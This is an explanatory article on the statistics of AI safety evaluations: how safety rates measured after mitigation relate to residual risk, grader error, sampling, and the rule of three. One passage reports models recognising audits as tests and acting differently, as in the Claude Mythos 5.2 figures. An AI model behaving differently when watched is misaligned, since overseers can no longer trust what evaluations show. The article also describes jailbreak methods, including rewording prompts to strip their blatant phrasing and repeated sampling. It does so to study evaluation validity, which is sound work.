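# How well AI safety evaluations measure the risk that remains after mitigations

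## What a safety rate measured after mitigation is

A safety evaluation of an AI system tests how often the system produces output that the tester counts as unsafe, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish many of the results in a document called a system card. When a test finds too many unsafe outputs, the developer adds a mitigation, which is any measure for reducing them, and tests again. The new result is a safety rate measured after mitigation. But regulators and customers usually want to know the residual risk, which is the harm that people should still expect in real use once the mitigations are in place. The safety rate is often the only number available, so people read it as a measure of that risk. This is sometimes justified, depending on how the developer produced the rate and how the product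 reaches its users.

### How a developer makes the number

The developer first picks hazard categories, the types of harm that the test will cover (self-harm, child exploitation, weapons), and writes or collects prompts for each. It then runs those prompts through one configuration of the system, meaning a particular version of the model with particular settings, filters and standing instructions. People can label the outputs, but they are slow and expensive, so developers commonly use an automated grader, an AI model or classifier that labels each output safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate is the number of outputs labeled unsafe divided by the number tested, and the safety rate is one minus the unsafe rate.

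OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its version of this figure the "safe completion rate", which is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's own safety policies. OpenAI modelled the prompts on challenging conversations from real use and built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. For GPT-5, a year earlier, OpenAI stated that graders based on large language models did the labelling. "Unsafe" therefore means against the developer's policy, as the grader applies it. A new policy, set of prompts or grader can change the rate while the model stays the same, and OpenAI warns against comparing its latest scores directly with those in older system cards.

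A safety rate also depends on whether evaluators count replies or whole conversations. In its standard tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI judged only the final reply, but in simulated mental-health conversations it scored the model's replies throughout and reported the share that complied with policy. If one reply in a twenty-reply conversation is dangerous, the unsafe rate is 5 percent when counted by reply, but the whole conversation fails when it is scored as a single unit.

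Testers who attack a system usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which the grader scores an attempt to elicit unsafe output as successful. This rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study in which Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent for two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting past a model's refusals. But the method with the higher rate got 392 tries at each goal, and the other got one. A prompt that draws an unsafe answer one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of doing so at least once in 392 tries.

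### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Developers train some mitigations into the model itself. In refusal training, they reward the model for declining harmful requests, which builds this behaviour into its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Other safeguards operate outside the model. A classifier may scan the request before the model receives it, or the answer before the user sees it. A system prompt may give the model standing instructions at the start of every conversation. A product rule may bar minors from a feature. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it sent queries on some topics to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

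Trained refusals apply wherever the model is used, whereas a filter or rule applies only to a particular product surface, such as an app, a website, a social network or a programming interface (API) that other companies use to build the model into their own software. In its July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company also offers one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

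*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that has no safety mitigations and refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation model as one that has gone through interventions such as refusal training or filtering. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so the pre-mitigation version may never have existed during development, and the developer has to build a "helpful-only" model for the test. Many published comparisons don't follow these definitions strictly. For example, OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but both models already have safety training.

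Bowen and colleagues want companies to publish both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation test results. The first test estimates how much harm the model could do if someone got past every safeguard, and the second estimates how well the safeguards hold. A model that refuses 98 percent of questions about weapons poses little danger in the other 2 percent if it has no useful information to give, but a model with expert knowledge could have the same refusal rate and be more dangerous.

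SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much the rate depends on the configuration tested. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, asked several variants of one OpenAI model to help evade the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The variant with no biological safeguards refused 0 percent of requests. An early variant with only the biological classifiers switched off refused 2.1 percent. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused 100 percent with the classifiers still off. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused 100 percent. A tester with access only to the production version would have recorded a perfect score before and after the update, and missed that the model's own refusals had almost disappeared in the early variant.

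In some cases, the early variant also swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion, a response that a binary label describes poorly. SecureBio thought the swap can reduce the direct risk, but that a user could still apply the advice to a harmful sequence.

### A fall from 10 to 2 percent

Suppose a company tests its chatbot with 1,000 harmful requests about self-harm, weapons, fraud and hate. A grader labels 100 of the answers unsafe, a rate of 10 percent. The company gives the model more refusal training, puts an output filter on its app, and runs the same 1,000 requests through the app. This time the grader labels 20 answers unsafe. The company announces that its unsafe rate has fallen from 10 percent to 2 percent, and a newspaper writes that the chatbot is five times safer.

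The 1,000 requests are a sample of those the company could have used, and a different thousand would have given a slightly different count. The usual measure of this sampling noise is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. For the second figure, the interval runs from roughly 1 to 3 percent. With 100,000 requests, it would shrink to between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. OpenAI reports such intervals beside the refusal rates in its fixed set of jailbreak tests.

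Suppose the grader misses half of the unsafe answers. The true rate after the fix is then 4 percent, but the test with 100,000 requests still gives an interval of 1.9 to 2.1 percent. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not correct a systematic error like the grader's.

Systematic error is a matter of measurement validity, the extent to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The true quantity that the test should estimate is called the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". The tester could count such answers perfectly, over any number of prompts, and learn nothing about safety. They also found real examples in a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, whose 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts under "political activities",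 they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine, yet a system that answered all ten would have looked unsafe on every one.

Validity also depends on what someone wants to conclude. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, separate the measurement (here, 20 flagged answers in 1,000) from the evaluation, which interprets it in context, and from the claim that someone then builds on it. The further the claim reaches beyond the measurement, the more support it needs. "On these requests, our grader now flags fewer of the app's answers" needs hardly any. "The chatbot does a fifth of the harm it used to do" requires at least this much:

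1. The test requests resemble the ones people send.
2. The test includes every serious hazard.
3. The tested configuration is the one people use.
4. The grader errs equally before and after the fix.

Suppose 900 of the company's test requests are blunt and 100 are indirect. Before the fix, the chatbot fails on 10 percent of each type. Afterwards, it fails on 10 blunt requests and still fails on 10 indirect ones, so its overall failure rate is the announced 2 percent. If real users make equal numbers of blunt and indirect requests, the failure rate in real use falls from 10 percent to about 5.6 percent.

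Picking prompts because an older model failed on them has a similar effect. OpenAI calls the lower refusal rates of its earlier models on its fixed jailbreak tests "expected", since the prompts came from attacks designed to defeat those models. It also warns that error rates on its challenging benchmark "are not representative of average production traffic". A newer model's gain on such prompts can be real, but it gives no reason to expect that safety in ordinary use has improved by the same factor.

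A further difficulty with resemblance is that current models often recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of that model's automated audit transcripts, a grader with access to readings of the model's internal states concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The share for Claude Opus 5 was 32 percent. The audits were part of an alignment assessment, so the 43 percent figure does not carry over to a count of unsafe replies. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, without which a reader cannot correct for it.

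The second condition fails if the chatbot can also edit photographs and nobody tested that. If the four tested categories account for 60 percent of the harm before the fix and sexual images of real people account for the other 40 percent, a fivefold cut in the tested harm reduces it from 60 to 12, but total harm falls only from 100 to 52. Even within the tested categories, the unsafe rate can overstate the reduction in harm because it counts an insult and a workable recipe for poison equally. If the 20 unsafe answers that remain after the fix are the worst of the original 100, harm has fallen by much less than the count.

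The company ran its second test through the app, with the filter on. If a quarter of all requests come through an unfiltered API, and the extra training alone lowers the rate there to 6 percent, then the rate across all users is 3 percent. A test can also overstate the risk. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards it uses in production, so ChatGPT users may well get fewer unsafe answers than the published scores suggest.

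The grader's mistakes distort the comparison least when their rate stays constant. If it misses half of the unsafe answers both times, the true rates are 20 percent and 4 percent, and the fall is still fivefold. False alarms don't cancel out in the same way, even at a constant rate. But a fix changes how a chatbot writes. The retrained model might open with a stern warning and then answer anyway, and a grader that previously caught every unsafe answer might now misclassify half of these as refusals. There would then be 40 unsafe answers, not the 20 flagged, and the true fall would be from 10 percent to 4 percent. Graders do react to style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case of the opposite error, in which Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe way of responding that their graders often labeled harmful, a mistake those graders rarely made with other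 models.

Each condition needs its own evidence. Sampling theory describes how far a result on chosen prompts can extend to other prompts, and researchers check whether it did by comparing test scores with records of live use. Reviews of published benchmarks show which hazards the tests leave out, which more careful grading could not reveal. Reviews of company reports can establish which configuration a company tested, but only tests of live products, such as those outsiders ran on xAI's chatbot Grok, can show what each product surface lets through. To learn how a grader errs, researchers have people label the same outputs it graded, separately for the system before and after mitigation.

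## What theory says a set of test prompts can establish

A developer that tests 1,000 prompts usually wants to draw conclusions about millions of requests it did not test. In a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chouldechova and colleagues treat this inference the way a statistician treats a drug trial. They argue that nobody can judge a measured rate until the tester has defined its estimand, the quantity the rate is meant to estimate.

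### What the measured rate estimates

Three choices define the estimand, the quantity an evaluation tries to estimate. The success criteria define which answers count as unsafe. The goal distribution specifies which harmful requests matter and how common each kind is. The test conditions specify everything else, such as the system's settings and what an attacker knows. Experts can't judge every answer and nobody has a complete list of harmful requests, so in practice evaluators use a grader in place of the success criteria and a list of prompts in place of the goal distribution.

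Two rates can be compared only if the quantities being estimated (the estimands) match and each is measured validly. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a mismatch with a trial that reports two-year survival on a new treatment and three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make the comparison valid. A company makes the same mistake if it measures its model's rate of unsafe responses on single questions before a fix and on long conversations afterwards.

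Repeating the same procedure does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where the benchmark enters a developer's training data between two tests. The second score may then reflect how well the model learned those prompts. Refusal training carries this risk because a company may train its model on the same requests it later uses to test it.

The tester also has to say which population of prompts the rate describes. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is less certain because the benchmark could have contained other questions, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A company that runs the same 1,000 prompts before and after a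 fix can therefore be nearly sure that its model improved on those prompts but much less sure that it improved on similar ones.

### One try or many

A tester who allows more tries per goal will usually record a higher attack success rate. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 1 percent, this gives 10 percent after 10 tries, 39 percent after 50, and 98 percent, the figure already mentioned, after 392. In the comparison of two jailbreaks, one method made its 392 tries by taking eight answers under each of 49 settings. The other refined its attack over 500 steps and then took a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted 392 of the 500 intermediate attacks as tries.

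They also ran an experiment to find out how much of the higher rate came from the way failures were counted. They gave the 100 harmful prompts from the original study to two chat versions of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They collected 49 answers to every prompt under each of the 49 settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. The share of the larger model's answers that failed stayed near 20 percent, except at the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one failure in 49 answers rose as the randomness increased.

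Greater randomness made failure less likely on many prompts, but on others it raised the chance of failure from practically zero to a small one. Small chances matter more when each prompt is answered many times. Suppose that under one setting 20 of 100 prompts always draw an unsafe answer and the other 80 never do, while under another setting every prompt draws one 20 percent of the time. With one answer per prompt, about 20 percent of prompts draw an unsafe answer under either setting. With 49 answers per prompt, the share that draws at least one unsafe answer is still 20 percent under the first setting but practically 100 percent under the second.

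In a further test, the team gave the smaller Llama 2 chat model each of Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts 50 times, at a very random setting and without a jailbreak. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 percent of the prompts. In Chu and colleagues' own tests of this model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88 percent, and many of the others stayed below 60. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two groups used different graders. Llama 2 is also an old model, and we can infer little about current models from its failure rates, but the arithmetic of repeated tries applies to any model that can give different answers to the same prompt.

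Newer work also finds that the two ways of counting give different results. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) collected five answers to each prompt in a public safety benchmark, then extended this to 150. For Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model from Google, the share of unsafe answers stayed at 0.63 percent, while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 84 to 290. The share of unsafe answers is the figure to use for ordinary users, since most of them ask once, but the number of prompts is closer to what a persistent attacker could find.

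*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that testing each prompt only once or a few times systematically underestimates the risk of failure. This is right about the number of prompts that can fail. But the average failure rate over many prompts has no such bias, even with one answer each, so one would expect the 0.63 percent to stay steady.

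Counting a request as a success if any one attempt succeeds also magnifies a grader's false alarms. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model responded to 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times each. A grader that searches for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. Two other graders found one for 80 and 50 percent of requests, and manual inspection found one for about 42 percent. Even if a model never answered unsafely, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 percent of its answers at random would record at least one success on about 63 percent of requests after 100 tries each.

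Another option is to label each prompt by majority vote over several answers, as in *The Instability of Safety* (2025). For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the majority verdict from 20 answers on 92.5 percent of prompts, and the paper recommends at least three answers per prompt. A majority vote gives a stable label, but it seems a poor choice for safety because a prompt that draws an unsafe answer 9 times in 20 still counts as safe.

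### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

Even when the counting method is settled, the prompts have to represent the harm in question. Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious of Chu and colleagues' prompt set because models appeared to fail so often without any jailbreak. The reported rates for plain requests ran from 31 percent for the smaller Llama 2 chat model to 52 percent for another small model, Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, they reached 80 to 94 percent. Many of the prompts were harmless, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, so the high rates are weak evidence that the models were very unsafe.

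Most of the ten "political activities" prompts are flawed because they begin with "can you" or "could you", which a model can reasonably treat as a question about its abilities. When asked whether it could generate policy proposals for a candidate, Llama 3 requested more details, which breaks no rule. Only one prompt, about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, clearly called for a violation of OpenAI's policy, and Llama 3 refused it.

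A bad prompt set distorts the measured effect of a mitigation as well as the starting rate. A developer could lower its unsafe rate on these 160 prompts by training its model to refuse questions about dating apps. This would count as an improvement on the test, but it would make the product less helpful without protecting users from harm.

Comparisons between hazard categories have a related problem. Nobody calibrates the prompts for difficulty, so those in one category may be much harder than those in another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a model a novice test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate. If the model fails more often in one category, the difference in prompts may fully explain it. The researchers consider the comparison sound when the prompts for both categories reflect what users actually send, because the two failure rates then describe how the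 system behaves in use.

### When a test finds no failures

After mitigation, a test may produce no failures at all, as in SecureBio's tests of variants with the full production safeguards. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured failure rate, p̂. When p̂ is zero, the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is also zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the interval then has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. For small tests, it recommends the Wilson score interval or an interval from a simple Bayesian model.

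A tester can also calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate when every prompt passes. If each of n independent prompts fails with probability p, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and that of 0.05 is about −3, so np ≈ 3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures gives a bound of 0.58 percent by this rule and 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, by the exact formula.

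The rule became known through medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues took it up in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) because surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique on the basis of one such study.

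Upper bounds can mislead people who use them to choose between mitigations. Suppose a company tests one filter on 520 prompts and another on 5,200, and finds no failures with either. The second filter's bound is ten times lower only because its test was larger, so choosing it for that reason would mistake more evidence for less risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds in later decisions can cause this kind of error, and recommends a full probability distribution that draws on everything already known. For an AI system, this could include the failure rate of the previous version. Such a distribution is harder to agree on than the 3/n bound, which anyone can check, because a developer and a regulator may start from different beliefs.

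The bound also applies only to the set as a whole. If the 520 prompts cover ten hazard categories with 52 prompts each, a result with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.6 percent in any one category. Bowyer and colleagues likewise argue that evaluators should treat the parts of a benchmark separately and not rely on its total size to justify the usual error bars.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

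A bound describes which rates remain plausible. A regulator may instead want to know how strongly a clean result favors the claim that a model is acceptable over the claim that it is dangerous. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) answers this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by the probability of that result if the model is acceptable.

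Let the dangerous model fail at rate p and the acceptable one at a lower rate, rp. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, which corresponds to a mitigation that halves the rate. The dangerous model passes n prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and the acceptable one with probability (1 − rp)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means that the result is not evidence for either model, and a ratio near 0 means that it strongly favors the acceptable one. With 520 prompts, p = 1 in 1,000 and r = 0.5, the ratio is 0.77. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the dangerous one falls from 50 to about 43 percent. If the rates are instead 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the same clean test gives a ratio of 0.07, and the probability falls from 50 to about 7 percent.

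| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio of that result (r = 0.5) | Prompts needed to keep the chance of a clean result below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 299,572 |

The last column uses a simpler standard than the likelihood ratio. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has just under a 5 percent chance of passing 299 prompts (0.99²⁹⁹), which is the rule of three applied in reverse. Kaur calls such a pass a false certification. At this failure rate, 138 prompts without a failure move the odds by a factor of two, and 458 move them by a factor of ten.

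The stakes determine how small the ratio should be. Kaur shows that a regulator should demand a ratio of 0.01 if they start from even odds and consider releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 percent and about 92,000 at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Kaur argues that a regulator can learn a good deal about common harms from a few hundred suitable prompts. Kaur accepts that benchmarks have problems, but calls it an overcorrection to conclude, as some critics do, that they are close to worthless. This seems right. The choice of r makes little difference to the argument, since comparing the dangerous model with a perfectly safe one (r = 0) would only halve the number of prompts required. The argument does depend on the failure rates, which Kaur had to assume, noting that published estimates for leading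 models are sparse.

One of Kaur's supporting claims is that, at a 1 percent failure rate with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This is less striking than it sounds, because both results favor the safer model. A model with a 1 percent failure rate would typically fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure favors the safer model by about 7 to 1, and a clean result favors it by about 14 to 1. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, one failure favors the more dangerous model and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

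Showing that a mitigation worked takes more data than bounding a single rate. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. With 520 prompts, the chance is 23 percent. The calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. A developer can instead give both versions the same prompts and compare the results pair by pair, which is one of the designs Bowyer and colleagues describe. This generally takes fewer prompts if the versions tend to fail on the same ones.

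### Failures too rare for the test

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to 1 in 10,000 requests in some hazard category. It will pass a 520-prompt test without a failure about 95 percent of the time. If users then send ten million requests of that kind, the expected number of unsafe answers is 1,000. This doesn't mean the test was faulty, since its upper bound of 0.58 percent allowed for as many as 58,000 failures. But readers who saw only a headline about a perfect score would not know that.

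A larger benchmark helps only up to a point. Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds under a fixed testing budget. Rescoring the same answers or combining them differently can't raise it. With 100,000 independent prompts and r = 0.5, a clean result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two if the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur wants developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence. Hardly anyone has measured the rates for biological or chemical misuse, so it is unknown whether any category is that rare.

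Each trial provides more evidence if a dangerous model and an acceptable one would perform very differently on it. Kaur imagines a team of skilled attackers that would succeed against a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and against an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the team fails once, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence for a rate of 1 in 2,000 over a rate of 1 in 1,000.

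The 90 and 10 percent figures are invented, and a real tester would have to estimate both. To estimate the first, the tester could have the team test a model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. If a team makes a hundred attempts and learns from each, those attempts count as one trial. To complete a second, the team has to start again with different people or a fresh random seed.

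In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer. This probability can be above zero even when the model refuses almost every time, whereas Kaur's ceiling for benchmarks assumes that each prompt either passes or fails. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. So they took the ten highest values in a small test, plotted them on a scale where the growth follows a straight line, and extended the line to a much larger number of prompts.

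Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for events that the small test may never have produced. But a forecast built on ten values can shift considerably with the choice of test set, and most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful output from Claude models released in 2024. The largest simulated deployment was 1,000 times the size of the test, which is far smaller than real use. Jones and colleagues also assumed that live prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but real attackers adapt.

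### Prompts that repeat one another

The rule of three and the likelihood ratio both assume independent trials. Prompts can differ in difficulty as long as the tester draws each one independently from the same population, and p is then the average failure rate. But people often write test prompts in families, by filling in a template or paraphrasing an earlier prompt, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the rest.

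Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ measures how strongly results within a family agree. With families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, Kaur's divisor is 3.4. A set of 520 prompts then carries about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.58 percent to roughly 2 percent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modeling the clustering directly for the final figure.

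AdvBench seems to contain a lot of repetition. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared its 520 prompts and found that over 45 percent were nearly identical to another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 percent were unique, against almost 94 percent in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. This repetition makes it hard to treat a clean run on AdvBench as 520 separate pieces of evidence. The effective sample size can't be determined from these figures, because it depends on how alike the model's results are within each group of similar prompts.

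Developers can easily check a test set for repetition. The test set in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, has 200 harmful queries, but only 162 are effectively unique, according to its documentation. All the near-duplicates came from one of its four sources. A confidence interval calculated as if all 200 were independent should be about 11 percent wider. If a run found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.9 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

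Sampling several answers to each prompt also creates families. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur uses these figures to calculate a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is the rate users face, from the published figures.

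### Prompts unlike real requests

Even when test prompts are drawn independently, a clean result limits the failure rate only for requests from the same source, unless some further assumption extends it to others. Suppose that 10 percent of live requests are of a kind missing from the test. Even if a clean 520-prompt run puts the failure rate on the other 90 percent below 0.58 percent, the overall rate could be as high as 10.5 percent. An extreme case is a test that omits an entire hazard category. Testers can correct the problem by reweighting the results if they have tested every kind of request and know how common each one is, but adding more prompts of the kinds already tested does not help.

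Golchin and Wetter argue that AdvBench and HarmBench, another common set, represent real attacks poorly because their wording is so blatant. The prompts are full of phrases such as "without getting caught", which even an unskilled attacker would avoid. When Golchin and Wetter reworded the AdvBench prompts to remove such wording but keep the harmful intent, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from about 4 to 88 percent. An AI model judged these results, and they don't establish how often attackers use either style. Still, when refusal depends this heavily on wording, the refusal rate on one set of prompts is weak evidence of how often a model would refuse requests worded differently.

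Kaur compared the same two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the user queries. A second measure, based on meaning, gave almost the same gap. A benchmark of attacks should differ from these queries, because most people in such a collection are asking ordinary questions. Researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks to find out whether the benchmarks resemble them, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur considers building one a higher priority than adding prompts to the existing benchmarks.

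## How grader errors distort a measured reduction

Even with representative prompts, a tester sees only how many outputs the grader labels unsafe, which can differ from how many are unsafe. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the grader labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of truly safe outputs that it labels safe. If a developer knows both, and neither changes when it adds a mitigation, a short formula converts the reported rates into true ones. If either changes, the formula can make the comparison between results before and after the mitigation less accurate than the raw figures would.

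All the formulas below count an unsafe output as the "positive" outcome, which is simpler in safety testing. Papers on the statistics of graders often count a correct answer as the positive instead, which swaps the two terms.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose a share t of a system's outputs is truly unsafe. With sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the grader flags a share Se of the unsafe outputs. It also flags a share 1 − Sp of the safe ones, and these are false alarms. The expected reported rate r is the sum of the two:

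r = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

The same formula can be written as r = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × t. A system that never produced an unsafe output would still get a reported rate of 1 − Sp on average, the grader's false-alarm rate. When the true rate falls by one percentage point, the reported rate falls by only Se + Sp − 1 points. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels carry no information.

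Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that a grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between them. In their example, each system is unsafe half the time and the grader labels 80 percent of each system's outputs correctly, but the reported unsafe rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on the first system, against 0.76 and 0.84 on the second. If the two systems were one chatbot before and after a mitigation, the mitigation would appear to have cut unsafe outputs by 23 percent even though it had no effect.

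### From the reported rate back to the true rate

Solving the formula for t gives

t = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It subtracts the false alarms, then scales up what is left to account for missed cases.

If a grader has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 both before and after a fix, and the reported unsafe rate falls from 22 to 11 percent, the fix appears to have halved the rate. Correcting for the grader's errors gives a rate of (0.22 − 0.10)/0.8, or 15 percent, before the fix and (0.11 − 0.10)/0.8, or 1.25 percent, after it, which is a twelvefold reduction. In 1,000 outputs after the fix, the grader flags about 110, of which about 99 are safe. These false alarms hide most of the improvement because their number barely changes as the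 real failures disappear.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the attack success rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly unsafe. It finds that the rate drops considerably for several attacks. This correction removes false alarms but does not add back the unsafe outputs that the grader missed. Precision also depends on the true rate, so in the example above it falls from 61 percent before the fix to 10 percent afterwards, although the grader has not changed. A developer who measured precision only before the fix would estimate the rate after the fix at 6.8 percent, more than five times the true rate.

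### Uncertainty from the calibration set

Nobody knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Developers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate when both values are estimates:

[r(1 − r)/n + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

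Here n is the number of outputs in the main test, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of truly unsafe and truly safe outputs in the calibration set. The standard error is the square root of this variance. When the true rate is low, t² is close to 0 and (1 − t)² is close to 1, so nearly all the uncertainty from calibration comes from the estimate of specificity.

Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with HIV tests of 225 pregnant participants in a study in East Africa. Twelve, or 5.3 percent, tested positive. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and specificity at 0.969. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80 percent of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which was based on 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If two of the 32 had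 tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been −1 percent.

The chatbot example has the same weakness. If the developer tests 1,000 outputs each time and the calibration set has 100 safe and 100 unsafe outputs, the 95 percent interval for the rate after the fix runs from −6.4 to 8.9 percent. Grading an unlimited number of outputs would barely narrow it, because 90 percent of the variance comes from the 100 safe outputs in the calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible. In this example, the calibration set would have about eight safe outputs per unsafe one, which would lower the standard error from 3.9 to 3.0 percentage points.

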